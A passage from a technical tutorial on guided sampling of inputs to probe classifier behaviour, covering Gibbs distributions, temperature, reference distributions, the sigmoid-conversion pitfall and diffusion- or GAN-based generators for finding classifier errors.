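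Subtracting from 1 doesn't work for models that predict a quantity, because a house worth $300,000 would get a target price of −$299,999. Kıral and colleagues replace the loss with exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference between the two predictions and σ sets how large a difference must be to matter. This score is 1 when the models agree and approaches 0 as their predictions move apart. They used a version with σ = 1 to compare two models of house prices, a linear regression and a support vector regression, and found that the predictions diverged as the numbers of bathrooms and storeys increased. If prices are in dollars and σ = 1, a difference of three dollars counts as almost complete disagreement, so the analyst must choose σ to suit the units or rescale the prices first.

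### Staying close to one input

The penalty R(x) can keep the answer near a particular input, which Kıral and colleagues call the anchor. Their penalty is the distance from the anchor raised to a power, and the analyst can weight each feature separately. Adding it to a fixed-label question produces counterfactuals if the label differs from the anchor's class, and similar inputs with the same prediction if the label matches. The penalty also works with the other questions, so a lender could look for uncertain predictions, or disagreements between models, among people resembling one applicant.

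The penalty needs an overall strength, λ, and if λ is too high the sampler will return inputs that are close to the anchor but don't show the behaviour. Take the applicant with six inquiries and 20 months, who has a 0.27 probability of being a good risk. Let G be the negative logarithm of the probability of "good" plus λ times the squared distance from this applicant, with ten months counting as much as one inquiry. The best-scoring applicants, ignoring the fact that inquiries come in whole numbers, are as follows:

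| λ | Inquiries | Months | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 21.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 31.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 50 | 0.88 |

With λ = 1, the best-scoring applicant is still a bad risk, so the penalty has outweighed the question. The class changes at λ = 0.125. For a model with many features, nobody can work out this value by algebra, so the practical solution is to try several values of λ.

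Distance is harder to define for images. Augustin and colleagues point out that the number of pixels that should change depends on the size of the object, so a penalty on the total change in pixels is too lenient for small objects or too strict for large ones. They locate the object in the original image and try to change it while preserving the background.

A penalty makes changes to a feature less likely but still allows them. If a feature must not change at all, such as an applicant's age, the analyst can fix its value and let the sampler vary the others. The question is then only about people of that age.

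### Flat scores and easy answers

A score can be lowest in the right place and still give the sampler little guidance on how to get there. In a search for good risks, both 1 − p and −log p fall as p, the probability of "good", rises, but they can fall by very different amounts. For an applicant with ten inquiries and a brand-new account, p is 0.018, and removing one inquiry lowers 1 − p by 0.011 and −log p by 0.49. Here 1 − p has saturated, meaning that it is nearly flat over a region where the behaviour is absent, and the sampler can stay in that region for a long time.

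Scores with a narrow range cause a related problem. The score 1 − p stays between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the worst possible applicant still gets 37% of the weight of the best. If most permitted inputs are bad answers, they will make up most of the sample.

The house-price score, exp(−d²/σ²), is flat where the models make exactly the same prediction, so a sampler that starts there has no slope to follow. It is also flat where the predictions differ greatly, which matters only if the analyst wants the largest differences. For boundary questions, Kıral and colleagues allow the score to use a model's raw output, such as the logit, instead of its probability. The squared logit is zero on the two-feature model's boundary and rises with distance from it without levelling off.

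Other functions work as intended, but the analyst learns nothing from their answers, such as the random-looking images that classifiers label as digits. Booth and colleagues give a similar example for a classifier that distinguishes corgis from bread, where small changes to an arbitrary image can bring both probabilities to 0.5. Limiting the inputs or penalizing unrealistic ones can exclude such answers.

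Confident errors pose another difficulty, because a score based only on the classifier's output can't distinguish them from confident correct predictions. If the score is the classifier's confidence in "trousers", for example, any ordinary picture of trousers scores very well. Booth and colleagues address this by removing trousers from the permitted inputs, so that every confident prediction of "trousers" should be a mistake.

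### Running the generated inputs through the classifier

The first thing to do with a generated sample is to run it through the classifier and see whether the inputs show the behaviour. Booth and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of the classifier's confidence for each question:

| Request | Target | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits read as a 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
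| Clothing mistaken for a pullover | 1 | 0.886 | 0.027 |
| Scenes with two blue spheres | 1 | 0.892 | 0.245 |

The last two averages are nearly the same, but the confidences behind them are spread differently. Almost all the pullover images fall about 0.11 short of the target, perhaps because the permitted inputs contain few images that would fool the classifier more completely. The confidence for the blue spheres varies much more, and since it can't exceed 1, some of those scenes must be far below the target. An analyst could keep the scenes that meet the request and discard the others. For clothing mistaken for trousers, Booth and colleagues list a sampling failure instead of an average.

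An average over all classes can hide a failure. In their earlier work on digits, Booth and colleagues averaged the difference between actual and target probabilities over all ten classes. One target was 0.46 for both 1 and 7, and 0.01 for every other digit. An image that got 0.92 for 1, 0 for 7 and 0.01 for each of the others would not split the probability between 1 and 7 as requested, but its average difference would be only 0.09. Checking the probabilities for 1 and 7 separately would reveal the problem.

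An analyst can catch many mistakes before sampling by computing G for a few inputs whose behaviour is already known. In the ten-digit comparison, computing G for one confusing image, one confident disagreement and one agreement is enough to show that the function ranks them in the wrong order.

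## Why the answer is a distribution, and what the temperature does

The analyst wants inputs that are varied as well as low-scoring, so the sampler draws them in proportion to exp(−G/τ) instead of searching for the single input with the lowest G. This weighting is the best compromise between low scores and variety, once variety is defined.

### Entropy and the Gibbs distribution

The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from a distribution p. Entropy is 0 if the distribution always produces the same input. It is log n if n inputs are equally likely, which comes to 0.69 for two inputs and 4.61 for a hundred. For continuous features, p is a density and the average is an integral:

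H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Kıral and colleagues define the answer to a question as the distribution that minimises

E_p[G] − τH(p)

where E_p[G] is the average score of inputs drawn from p. The temperature τ is the price of variety: it sets how much worse the average score may get in return for one more unit of entropy.

Two applicants from the two-feature credit model illustrate the compromise. Suppose they are the only permitted inputs and τ is 1. Both have 20 months, and in a search for good risks, the one with two inquiries scores 0.31 and the one with six scores 1.31.

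| Share of the sample given to the first applicant | Average G | Entropy | Average G minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 73% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

No other split does better than 73% to 27%, and these shares are exp(−0.31) and exp(−1.31). A four-step proof shows that the same holds for any guidance function and any set of inputs, as long as the total weight is finite.

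1. Let Z = ∫ exp(−G(x)/τ) dx be the total weight, and let p*(x) = exp(−G(x)/τ)/Z. This is the Gibbs distribution.

2. Taking logarithms gives G(x) = −τ log p*(x) − τ log Z.

3. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any distribution p,

E_p[G] − τH(p) = τ E_p[log p(x) − log p*(x)] − τ log Z

4. The average on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The last term doesn't depend on p. The objective is therefore lowest when p = p*.

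Searching for a single optimum is a special case of searching for a distribution. Kıral and colleagues point out that if we allow only narrow distributions of a fixed width, each concentrated around one point, they all have the same entropy, so the problem reduces to finding the point where G is lowest.

### Starting from a reference distribution

Maximising entropy favours an even spread over all permitted inputs, but some inputs may be more plausible than others before anyone asks a question. A reference distribution p₀ expresses this. The objective then charges for departing from p₀ instead of rewarding entropy:

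E_p[G] + τ KL(p‖p₀)

The same four steps give the solution p(x) = p₀(x) exp(−G(x)/τ)/Z. If p₀ is uniform over a box, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the box's volume minus the entropy, so the two objectives have the same solution. The entropy version therefore also has a reference distribution, which is uniform in whatever features the analyst uses. Replacing months with the logarithm of months would change this reference distribution.

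Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach the same formula without choosing a temperature first. They study what excites one internal feature of an image model, so a high activation takes the place of a low G. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a set level, they pick the one closest to the distribution of natural images in KL divergence. The solution is p₀(x) exp(βs(x))/Z, where s is the activation and β corresponds to 1/τ. Raising β always raises the average activation, unless every input has the same activation. An analyst can therefore choose the average activation the sample should have and search for the one temperature that produces it.

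A simpler alternative is to keep only the inputs whose scores pass a threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the two methods reach the same average score, the Gibbs distribution is at least as close to the reference distribution p₀. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they measured each distribution's distance from p₀ by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. At an average score of 6, the distance was 0.42 for the thresholded distribution and 0.31 for the Gibbs distribution. A threshold also tends to fill the sample with inputs that barely pass, and moving the threshold slightly can replace many of those inputs.

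This result depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) proves that KL divergence is the only penalty for leaving p₀ under which, for every loss, the Gibbs distribution is optimal and the minimum value is the same as in the proof above. Other penalties generally give a different weighting.

### The connection to Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule updates a prior distribution by multiplying it by a likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possibility. Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that the resulting posterior also solves a minimisation problem. As *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) restates it, the posterior is the unique minimiser of Zellner's measure of information loss, which amounts to the average negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024)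 describes this as a balance between staying close to the prior and staying close to the evidence. The quantity minimised is the objective above with p₀ as the prior, the negative log-likelihood as G, and a temperature of 1.

With cross-entropy, the correspondence is exact. In a search for good risks, exp(−G) is the classifier's probability of "good", so at a temperature of 1 an applicant's weight is p₀(x) times that probability. If p₀ described real applicants and the classifier's probabilities were correct, the sample would follow the distribution of real good risks. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is raised to the tenth power, which gives the posterior for an applicant who was independently labelled ten times and came out "good" every time. The sample no longer resembles typical good risks because it over-represents the clear cases.

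In Bayes-TrEx, the noise level σ acts as a temperature. If G is half the squared miss, then τ is σ², so the usual σ of 0.05 gives a temperature of 0.0025. Booth and colleagues note that a smaller σ makes the distribution more sharply peaked and harder to sample, while a larger σ brings it closer to the data distribution.

The spread of the answer, however, means something different from the spread of an ordinary posterior. A wide posterior for a planet's mass means that astronomers don't know the mass, and more observations would narrow it. A distribution over inputs to one known model is wide because many different inputs meet the request, and Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, points out that it would stay just as wide if the model were perfect. The analyst has to average over several models before any of the spread comes from uncertainty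 that more data could reduce.

### One feature at four temperatures

Suppose a classifier has a single feature x, which may lie anywhere from −3 to 3, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). The analyst asks which inputs belong to class 1 and uses cross-entropy, so G(x) = log(1 + exp(−2x)). The score falls from 6.0 at x = −3 to 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.002 at x = 3. The single best input is x = 3 at every temperature, since dividing G by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. The distribution does change:

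| Temperature | Mean of x | Value exceeded by 90% of the sample | Share that the classifier puts in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | −2.1 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.37 | −0.1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.2 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2.56 | 2.1 | None |

At a temperature of 10, the sample is nearly uniform. At a temperature of 1, about one input in eight is still in the wrong class, because the score at the decision boundary is only 0.69 worse than the best score.

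At a temperature of 0.1, practically every input shows the behaviour. The density grows about 500-fold between x = 0 and x = 1.3, then stays fairly flat, only doubling between x = 1.3 and x = 3. Around 88% of the sample lies above 1.3. The flatness agrees with the classifier's probabilities for class 1, which are 0.93 at x = 1.3 and 0.998 at x = 3, so the classifier treats every input in that range as a clear case of class 1.

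The optimum alone doesn't show the range, so an analyst who saw only x = 3 might conclude that class 1 requires a value of about 3. Even that number comes from the limits, not the classifier. With limits of −5 and 5, the optimum would be 5. The sample mean would move too, but the density would still rise steeply below 1.3 and level off above it.

At a temperature of 0.01, the sample starts to separate inputs with a probability of 0.98 from those with 0.998, a distinction few questions require. A reasonable rule is to use the highest temperature at which nearly all of the sample shows the behaviour, because lower temperatures reduce variety without improving the answer much. There is no general formula for that temperature. Kinjo mostly used 1 and lists the lack of a principled way to choose as a limitation. In a test with simulated data, an average of about 9% of generated inputs met the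 request without guidance, compared with 68% at a temperature of 0.5.

Temperatures can be compared only when the scores are on the same scale. Multiplying G by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a temperature of 0.1 that suits cross-entropy could be far too low for squared errors in dollars.

The effect of τ also depends on where the analyst puts the penalty for moving away from a particular input. In the general form of Kıral and colleagues, the penalty R(x) is part of G, so a lower temperature sharpens the loss and the penalty together without changing which input is best. Kinjo puts closeness to the original record into p₀, where τ doesn't affect it. The most probable input then minimises the loss plus τ times the distance. Kinjo uses this to prove that an ordinary counterfactual, found by balancing loss against distance, is the most probable input under such a distribution.

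In this version, lowering the temperature has the same effect on the peak as weakening the penalty. For the applicant with six inquiries and 20 months, keeping a penalty of strength 1 inside p₀ and setting the temperature to 1, 0.1 and then 0.01 would give the same three best-scoring applicants as the penalty strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01 did.

### Linear regression, where the answer has a formula

For most models, nobody can write down the Gibbs distribution explicitly, but Kıral and colleagues prove a theorem that gives it for linear regression. The model predicts a quantity as ŷ(x) = ξ·x + b, where ξ holds one slope per feature and b is the intercept. The question is which inputs would make the model predict w.

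They don't use a single fitted set of parameters. They give every possible set a weight of exp(−F/τ), where F is half the average squared error on the training data. The result is a bell curve centred on the ordinary least-squares fit, with covariance τ(DᵀD/N)⁻¹. Here N is the number of training records, and D is a table with one row per record and an extra column of ones for the intercept. (The theorem as printed gives the inverse of this covariance, but the derivation in the appendix has it right.)

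The score is the squared error averaged over these parameters. For any uncertain prediction, the average squared miss equals the squared miss of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. In linear regression this variance is smallest at the mean of the training inputs, x̄, and grows with distance from it. With half the squared error as the loss, and without a constant, the score is

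G(x) = ½(ŷ(x) − w)² + (τ/2)(x − x̄)ᵀA⁻¹(x − x̄)

where ŷ now uses the least-squares fit and A is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The second term penalises inputs that are far from the training data, measured against how much the data vary in each direction. Nobody added this penalty. It appears because the different versions of the model agree near the data and fan out away from them.

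Dividing by τ to get the Gibbs distribution cancels the τ in the second term, leaving the exponent of a bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the training inputs. In effect the theorem supplies a reference distribution fitted to the data. The mean of the answer is

x̄ + Cov(x, ŷ)/(τ + Var(ŷ)) × (w − average prediction)

Take one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, a slope of 2, an intercept of 0, a target of 6 and a temperature of 1. Solving 2x = 6 directly gives x = 3. The score is ½(2x − 6)² + ½x², which is lowest at x = 2.4, and the distribution is a bell curve with mean 2.4 and variance 0.2. The prediction at 2.4 is 4.8, short of the target, because an input of 3 would be three standard deviations from the training mean. At a temperature of 0.1 the mean is 2.93 and the variance 0.02. At 10 they are 0.86 and 0.71, most of the way back to the training data. (The appendix omits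 the division by τ in its last step, so its formula for the spread is right only at a temperature of 1.)

With a single fixed set of parameters and two or more features, the second term disappears and no probability distribution answers the question. If the slopes are 2 and 1 and the target is 6, then (3, 0), (0, 6) and (−100, 206) all score zero, as does every other point on an infinite line. The total weight Z is then infinite, so dividing by it can't turn the weights into probabilities. The credit model has the same problem if its inputs have no limits, since its boundary passes through the applicant with 200 inquiries and continues forever. According to Kinjo, it is sufficient that the loss is never negative and the reference distribution has a finite total, as a box or a bell curve does.

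Parameter uncertainty fixes the problem too. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. At a temperature of 1, the answer is centred on (2, 1). Its variance along the line where the prediction is constant is 1, the same as in the data. The question doesn't favour any point on that line, so in this direction the sample only reproduces the variation in the training inputs.

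However, the strength of the pull towards the data depends partly on the set-up. F is an average over records, so the uncertainty about the parameters doesn't shrink as records accumulate. Standard Bayesian regression, where it does shrink, corresponds to a parameter temperature equal to the noise variance divided by N. At that temperature, with 1,000 records, a noise variance of 1 and inputs still sampled at τ = 1, the one-feature answer would be centred on 2.999. In the two-feature case, the sample would stretch along the line with a standard deviation about 32 times that of the data. These inputs would be hardly more useful than those from an infinite line, so with a large dataset the analyst would still have to set limits or choose a reference distribution.

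### Why typical samples differ from the optimum

With one or two features, the most probable input at least lies among the samples, but with many features it usually doesn't. For example, in a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, but the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 100 terms that average 1 each, so samples lie about 10 away from it. A bound that Zhou and colleagues derive implies that the chance of a sample falling within 5 of the origin is less than one in a million.

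There is much more room further out. A thin shell at distance 10 has 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 5. The density there is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times lower, which isn't enough to offset the extra volume.

The effect of a given temperature depends on the number of features. If G rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, the average score in the sample exceeds that minimum by τ/2 per feature. At a temperature of 1, the gap is 1 for two features and 50 for a hundred. A temperature that works well for a table with few columns may be much too high for images, unless most directions have no effect on the score.

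Activation maximisation searches for one input that excites a unit as strongly as possible. Zhou and colleagues show that if the search also penalises unnatural images, its result is the most probable point of a Gibbs distribution whose reference distribution encodes the penalty. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto that point. The image at that point can be extreme in ways that hardly any sample drawn at a higher temperature would be.

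Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 internal features of DINOv3, an image model. For each feature, they drew four images from an approximate Gibbs distribution and produced four more by activation maximisation. Average activations were similar (16.2 and 16.5). Without being told which method had made the images, four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for sampling and 1.92 for maximisation.

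This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to sampling, because the methods also differed in their reference distribution. Only the sampler used a diffusion model trained to produce realistic images. A search for the single best image within the diffusion model's range would separate the two effects.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán instead get variety by finding images that excite a neuron to the chosen level and are as far apart as possible. These images show how widely inputs that produce that activation can vary, but they aren't a sample from a stated distribution. If a third of them contain smoke, that fraction has no particular meaning, whereas in a Gibbs sample it would estimate the probability of smoke under p₀ and G.

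### Averages, and when one optimum is enough

The mean can be a poor summary of a sample because it may not show the behaviour even if every sampled input does. If the inputs lie along a curve or in separate clusters, their mean may fall in the empty space between them.

In an example from Kinjo with real data, a model predicted monthly Japanese search interest in the manga series *One Piece*, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the previous month's searches for two other terms. The question was which searches would bring the prediction up to a chosen high level. For all 110 starting months, every sampled input brought it within about 3.9 points of the target, a squared error of at most 15. But the squared error at the mean of each month's sampled inputs averaged 29.4, with a standard deviation of 115.7 across months, so the mean must have worked well for many months and failed badly for some.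 An analyst who needs one representative input can choose a sampled one near the middle, which at least gives a prediction close to the target.

Sometimes one optimum answers the question. A rejected applicant may need only one realistic change to aim for. An engineer who wants to know whether any permitted input fools the classifier has the answer as soon as a search finds one. Kinjo considers the peak a suitable summary when the inputs that meet the request form a single cluster, or when the chosen peak has a clear meaning of its own.

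In these cases, minimising the objective directly is better than picking the sampled input with the highest estimated density. In Kinjo's simulated test with ten features, the input picked from the sample had a squared error of 1.82, while direct minimisation reached 0.017. Density estimates from a few thousand points are unreliable in ten dimensions, and the sample may contain nothing close to the peak.

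## Choosing which inputs can appear in the answer

A generated sample depends on both the classifier and the reference distribution p₀, because the sampler multiplies p₀ by exp(−G/τ). Kıral, Aydın and Birbil acknowledge this in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior* (2025) by defining entropy relative to a base measure, the weighting that counts as an even spread.

### An even spread depends on the units

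Suppose a lender permits incomes from $20,000 to $200,000 and asks no question, so that G is constant. A sampler that spreads its draws evenly over income puts 17% of them below $50,000. If it spreads them evenly over the logarithm of income, 40% fall below $50,000, because the range from $20,000 to $40,000 now gets as many draws as the range from $100,000 to $200,000. A plot of this second sample by income would show a concentration of low earners that the classifier did not cause.

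The choice of reference still affects the sample when the analyst asks a question. Suppose the decision boundary is at $60,000, and exp(−G/τ) is a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of $20,000. With an even reference on income, the sample peaks at $60,000. With an even reference on log income, a histogram of incomes peaks at about $52,000, although the best score is still at $60,000. Plotting the first sample on a logarithmic axis also moves its peak, to about $66,000.

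A claim that generated applicants cluster at some value therefore needs a comparison sample. The simplest way to get one is to run the same program with the same settings but a constant G, so that it samples from the reference distribution alone. If a peak appears in both samples, it is at least partly due to the reference distribution.

### Limits, fixed features and penalties

The simplest deliberate choice is a box, which sets a minimum and maximum for each feature and spreads p₀ evenly between them. A box needs no training data, and anyone can check it. It also allows inputs unlike any in the collected data, which helps when the analyst is looking for behaviour there.

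But a box doesn't capture how features are related. Nobody can have opened more accounts in the past year than in their whole life, but if both counts have the same limits, about half the box breaks this rule. With five such pairs of features, only about 3% of the box would be possible. When there are many features, most of the box also lies near its surface. With 23 features, as in the FICO credit data, about 91% of evenly spread inputs have at least one feature within 5% of the top or bottom of its range.

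Kıral and colleagues generated applicants on whom two credit models disagreed, and some of these applicants may be impossible. Compared with the test data, they tended to have fewer accounts, more accounts opened in the past 12 months, and more months since opening the latest one. Someone who last opened an account 20 months ago can't have opened any in the past year. The published plots show one feature at a time, so we can't tell how many of the generated applicants contain this contradiction. An analyst who knows such a rule can enforce it by giving zero weight to inputs that break it.

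Fixing one feature, such as setting age to 25, doesn't guarantee that the other features are consistent with it. The sampler could still generate a 25-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

A penalty for moving away from a real record is softer. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance, it multiplies the weight by a bell curve around the record with variance τ/(2λ). For λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 2.2 inquiries at a temperature of 1 and 0.7 at a temperature of 0.1. To favour real records in general, the analyst can put a bell curve around every training record and use their sum as p₀. This preserves many combinations that occur in the data, but in a table with many columns the records are far apart, and the bell curves can give weight to impossible combinations in the gaps.

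Zhou and colleagues point out that a penalty can act as an unintended reference distribution. People searching for an image that excites a unit often penalise differences between neighbouring pixels to suppress noise. This can make the images too smooth, and a viewer may mistake the smoothness for something the unit responds to.

### The sigmoid trap

Samplers that follow gradients are easiest to run on unbounded variables. Programs therefore often sample an unbounded number z and convert it into a feature between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, x = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This conversion also changes the reference distribution.

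The feature x is 0.99 at z = 4.6, 0.999 at z = 6.9 and 0.9999 at z = 9.2. If equal stretches of z get equal weight, the range from 0.99 to 0.999 gets as much weight as the range from 0.999 to 0.9999, and so on without end. In terms of x, the weight is

exp(−G(x)/τ) / (x(1 − x))

The total of these weights is infinite whenever G is bounded, so the sampler has nothing to converge to.

The program will still produce a sample. Suppose G is constant, z starts at 0, and each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. (Kıral and colleagues report a step size that gives the same amount of noise for one of their other FICO runs.) After n steps, z has a standard deviation of 0.1√n, and x is within 1% of an edge whenever z is beyond ±4.6.

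| Steps | Standard deviation of z | Chains within 1% of an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 14.1 | 75% |
| 200,000 | 44.7 | 92% |

Running the sampler for longer makes this problem worse, although longer runs normally improve a sample. If 23 features drifted independently, about 17 of them would be within 1% of an edge after 20,000 steps. A guidance function that varies can keep a feature in the middle for a long time, especially at a low temperature. But once z is large, x hardly changes with z, so G is nearly flat and nothing pulls the feature back.

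One way to correct this is to multiply the weight by the Jacobian term x(1 − x), which is the slope of the sigmoid. This cancels the division in the formula, so a constant G gives an even spread over x, with 2% of the sample within 0.01 of 0 or 1. In practice, the analyst adds −τ log(x(1 − x)) to G for each converted feature. If the analyst forgets the factor τ, a temperature of 0.1 raises the correction to the tenth power, and a sample that should be even lies mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

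The alternative is a proper prior on z, a reference distribution with a finite total. A normal distribution with standard deviation s adds τz²/(2s²) to G. If s is 1, 95% of the reference distribution lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and almost none of it is near an edge. That is a poor choice for credit data, because scaling each feature by its smallest and largest recorded values puts an applicant with no recent inquiries on an edge. Setting s to about 1.8 brings the distribution much closer to an even spread.

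Kıral and colleagues used the sigmoid conversion to compare logistic regression with XGBoost. They report running four chains of 20,000 steps but don't say whether they added a penalty or a Jacobian term. Their guidance function is bounded on features between 0 and 1, so without a term like these the total weight would be infinite. The shifts towards few accounts, many recent ones and long gaps could reflect real disagreement between the models, but they could also come from the chains drifting towards the edges.

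Kıral and colleagues estimate that their 6,000 retained inputs are equivalent to about 3,780 independent ones. This counts against free drift, because successive points on a free random walk are so alike that the figure should be far lower. A run with the same settings but a constant G would show how much of the pattern comes from the conversion.

### Scenes that a program draws

For images, an analyst can sometimes write the reference distribution by hand, as Booth and colleagues did for the CLEVR scenes. The sampler changes the list of objects that the program renders as a scene, and the reference distribution gives the probability of each list. Every sampled picture is therefore a valid scene.

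The list can also include objects that were absent from the classifier's training data, such as cones. Booth and colleagues added cones to the list, removed cubes, and looked for scenes that the classifier would confidently label as containing one cube. The classifier's confidence averaged 0.98 on the resulting scenes, and saliency maps suggested that it was classifying cones as cubes.

This approach works only where a program can produce the inputs, and the programmer's choices determine how often each kind of scene appears. It can also be slow. The drawing program provided no gradient, so the sampler had to try random changes. Each step took 3.75 seconds, and Booth and colleagues usually stopped after 500 samples.

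### Learned generators

Nobody can write down a distribution of handwritten digits or faces, so researchers train a generator on examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In both cases, the sampler moves through latent vectors z, the generator g (the decoder, in a VAE) turns each one into an image, and the guidance function scores g(z).

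Booth and colleagues use a standard normal distribution as the reference distribution p(z), so the weight is p(z) exp(−G(g(z))/τ). Kıral and colleagues describe a flat weight on z, which has the same flaw as the sigmoid conversion. If the decoder's pixels stay between 0 and 1, the classifier's loss is bounded but the latent space is not, so the total weight is infinite.

Their digit generator uses latent vectors of ten numbers. Draws from a standard bell curve in ten dimensions typically lie about 3.2 from the origin. If a sampler spread its draws evenly through a ball of radius 10, only one in 100,000 would fall within that distance, and the decoder would have had little training on the rest. Adding τ‖z‖²/2 to G restores the bell curve. A penalty for moving away from a starting image can also make the total finite, and Kıral and colleagues include one in some of their digit examples.

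A generator also makes the search much smaller. In Booth and colleagues' experiments with digits and clothing, each latent vector had five numbers, while each image had 784 pixels. But varying five numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and the sample can't show how the classifier behaves on the rest.

Booth and colleagues compared the realism of images from a VAE and a GAN using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic sets. The distance for digits was 72 with the VAE and 12 with the GAN, and for clothing it was 88 with the VAE and 29 with the GAN. However, GANs may leave out some kinds of image that occur in the data. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, add that GANs are often unstable to train. They describe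 diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise in many steps, as the current standard. Diffusion models are slow, and Zhou and colleagues needed 96 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card.

The generator's training data need not match the classifier's. Booth and colleagues studied two digit classifiers, one trained on photographs of house numbers and one also trained on unlabelled handwritten digits. The first classified 61% of real handwritten digits correctly, and the second 71%. The researchers then used a GAN trained on handwritten digits to generate images that each classifier labelled with high confidence, and checked ten per digit by hand. The labels were correct for 80% of the first classifier's images but only 72% of the second's, which they take as a sign of overconfidence. With only about 100 images per classifier, this gap could easily be chance.

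### Separating the generator's share from the classifier's

A search can fail because of the classifier, the generator or the sampler. Booth and colleagues rarely found ambiguous digits with the GAN, either because its latent space was hard to sample or because the classifier was seldom uncertain about sharp images.

To find out, they trained a new classifier to be ambiguous on purpose. They trained it to split its probability equally between 0 and 1 for any image of a 0, between 1 and 2 for any image of a 1, and so on, with 9 paired with 0. They then searched for ambiguous images with the same GAN, and sampling succeeded for all ten pairs. They therefore attributed the earlier failures to the classifier rather than the GAN.

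The control shows that the sampler can work with this GAN, but it was an easy test. Every image of a 0 was a correct answer to the question about 0 and 1, so roughly a tenth of the generator's output qualified. With the original classifier, the target is much smaller, though at least one pair of digits must have some qualifying images. If the latent vector moves gradually from one that gives a clear 1 to one that gives a clear 7, the classifier's probabilities also change gradually, so at some point its two highest probabilities must be equal. The sampler may have missed the narrow bands of latent vectors where this happens. A better control would use a classifier with a narrow band of ambiguity of known width.

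Booth and colleagues also failed to find ambiguous CLEVR scenes. They suggest that the classifier is overconfident, since its accuracy is only about 60%. They report no similar control for CLEVR, so the sampler could equally have missed ambiguous scenes that do exist.

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments on DINOv3, published in May 2026, use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs as the reference distribution. The distribution of generated inputs stays as close to this reference as a required average activation allows, a rule they call the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. To test the generator's influence, they repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces.

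With the face model, one automatic rating of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow reference distribution can distort the answer. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because they measure how good a picture looks, not whether it shows what the feature responds to. The formula is stronger evidence, because an input with zero probability under p₀ also has zero probability in the answer. A generator that can only produce faces will therefore never reveal a feature's response to candles.

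They also measured how far stronger guidance moves the sample from the reference distribution, using a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes. For each guidance strength, they generated 2,000 images and compared them with 2,000 unguided images using the kernel inception distance, another statistical comparison of image sets.

| Guidance | Average activation | Distance from unguided images |
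|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The distance has to grow somewhat, since ordinary images hardly activate this feature. The table doesn't show whether the sampler moved further than necessary, or whether the strongly guided images still looked natural.

Stronger guidance can also change the subject of the images. For another feature, images with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like a tennis court's, often with no ball. Images with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings.

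### Images that leave their category

In a search for errors, guidance can make the labels wrong. Suppose the analyst asks a generator for cats that the classifier doesn't recognise as cats. The label "cat" comes from the request, so it is correct only if the generator produced a cat. Guiding the generator towards images that the classifier gets wrong can also push it towards images that aren't cats.

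Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, call it a failure of conformity when a generated image no longer looks like its intended class. They show images that two earlier methods, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, generated as cats but that no longer look like cats. One looks more like a tiger. If the classifier labels that image "tiger", its sensible answer is counted as an error.

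Their own method, RiskyDiff, gives a diffusion model the category's name and a numerical summary typical of its real images. At each denoising step, it adjusts the image to increase the classifier's loss on the requested label and the image's agreement with the category name, as scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The corresponding guidance function would be minus the classifier's loss, minus λ times the CLIP agreement score. However, RiskyDiff rescales the gradient at every step, so its images aren't a sample from the Gibbs distribution for that function.

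For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, these were the error rates on images from each method:

| Dataset | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 44.1% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
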